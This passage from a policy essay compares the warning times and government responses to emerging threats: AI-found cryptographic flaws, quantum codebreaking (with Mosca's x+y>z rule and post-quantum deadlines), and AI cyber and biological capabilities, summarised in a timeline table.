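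The government and two companies therefore have a detailed warning that banks, hospitals and other governments lack. Secrecy is reasonable while a flaw has no fix, since publishing it would help attackers first, but it also prevents the owners of vulnerable systems from starting repairs that may take years. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. That month, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, since nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

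### A forecast ability with official deadlines

Governments have treated one danger to cryptography very differently. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, a machine that exploits the physics of very small particles, could factor numbers fast enough to break RSA. Nobody had built such a machine then, and nobody has publicly shown one that can do it since. Governments prepared anyway:

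- In December 2016 NIST asked researchers to submit methods that would withstand a quantum computer.
- In May 2022 a presidential memorandum set the goal of moving US government systems to such methods, as far as feasible, by 2035.
- In August 2024 NIST published the first three finished standards.
- In November 2024 it proposed discouraging the most common RSA keys after 2030 and forbidding them after 2035.
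- In March 2025 Britain's cyber security centre told organisations to plan their move by 2028, finish the most urgent parts by 2031 and complete it by 2035.

None of these deadlines predicts when the machine will arrive. They state when the defence should be ready, which officials could decide while experts still disagreed by decades about the threat. The Canadian researcher Michele Mosca gave them a simple rule for doing so. Let x be the number of years for which information must stay secret, y the years needed to change systems, and z the years until somebody has the machine. Trouble follows if

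x + y > z.

x matters because a spy can copy encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose medical records must stay secret for 20 years, a health service needs 10 years to change its systems, and the machine is 15 years away. Records sent just before the change is complete must stay secret until year 30, but a spy could read them from year 15. The health service should have started 15 years ago, even though a change begun today would finish five years before the machine arrives. In the official's virus rule x is zero, so Mosca's rule simply compares response time with warning time.

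Several things made early action easier in cryptography than in biology. Shor's result showed exactly which systems would fail, so officials knew what to replace. Governments could begin with their own computers, and no company had to withdraw a profitable product. Even with these advantages, the response has been very slow. NIST took more than seven and a half years from its request to publish the first standards, and the deadlines allow another 11 years to adopt them.

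AI complicates the plan. The deadlines depend on ordinary computers not breaking today's RSA keys first, and the HAWK attack shows that AI can also find flaws in the proposed replacements. NIST had prepared for such flaws. One of its first three standards uses different mathematics from the other two, and in March 2025 NIST chose another method as a backup in case its main choice for encryption fails.

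### How the intervals compare

The table gives the warning time and response time in each case. For cryptography, it uses the HAWK attack.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity | Cryptography | Quantum codebreaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range warning | July 2023 | Late 2023 | None comparable | 1994 |
| Developer's public notice | 18 June 2025 | 10 December 2025 | None comparable | Does not apply |
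| Ability arrives | 17 July 2025 (assumed) | 7 April 2026 | 28 July 2026 (first shown) | Not yet |
| First strong safeguard | 22 May 2025 | 7 April 2026 | 29 July 2026 | August 2024 |
| First binding US act on this danger | Screening rule under revision when ability arrived | 12 June 2026 | None reported by 5 December 2026 | May 2022 |
| From notice to ability | 29 days | 118 days | No notice | More than 30 years since first warning |
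| From ability to safeguard | 56 days early | Same day | 1 day | Early |
| From ability to binding act | No act in time | 66 days | At least 130 days | Early |

Some of these figures depend on the starting points chosen. For example, if the cyber ability arrived with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI's notice came about two months ahead instead of four. But no reasonable starting point would make a developer's notice long enough for a new law, since even California's SB 53, the quickest of the four safeguards timed earlier, took 12 months. The long-range warnings came about 24 and 30 months ahead, which was enough time for California's law, New York's law, or the US screening rule if it had stayed in force.

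The quantum warning was both early and exact. In the other cases, the warnings that came early enough to be useful were the least specific, and only the developers got specific warnings in time to use them. Governments moved quickly only after Mythos Preview had demonstrated the danger.

Three recent cases and one still in progress cannot show what would have happened without warning. Anthropic might have withheld Mythos Preview even if nobody had published a forecast about cyberattacks. The Commerce Department acted on a report about one product, and might have done the same had the report come as a surprise. The influence of a forecast is easier to trace in biology, because Anthropic decided to build its safeguards while its newest model did not need them. But the company had already promised such safeguards in its own policy, and that promise may have mattered as much as the forecast.

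Comparing developers could help to separate the effect of warnings from the effect of companies' prior commitments. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud could read the same public warnings as other developers, but had no comparable safety frameworks as of November 2025. If they released equally capable models without biological safeguards, that would suggest that a warning does little unless a company has already committed to act on it.
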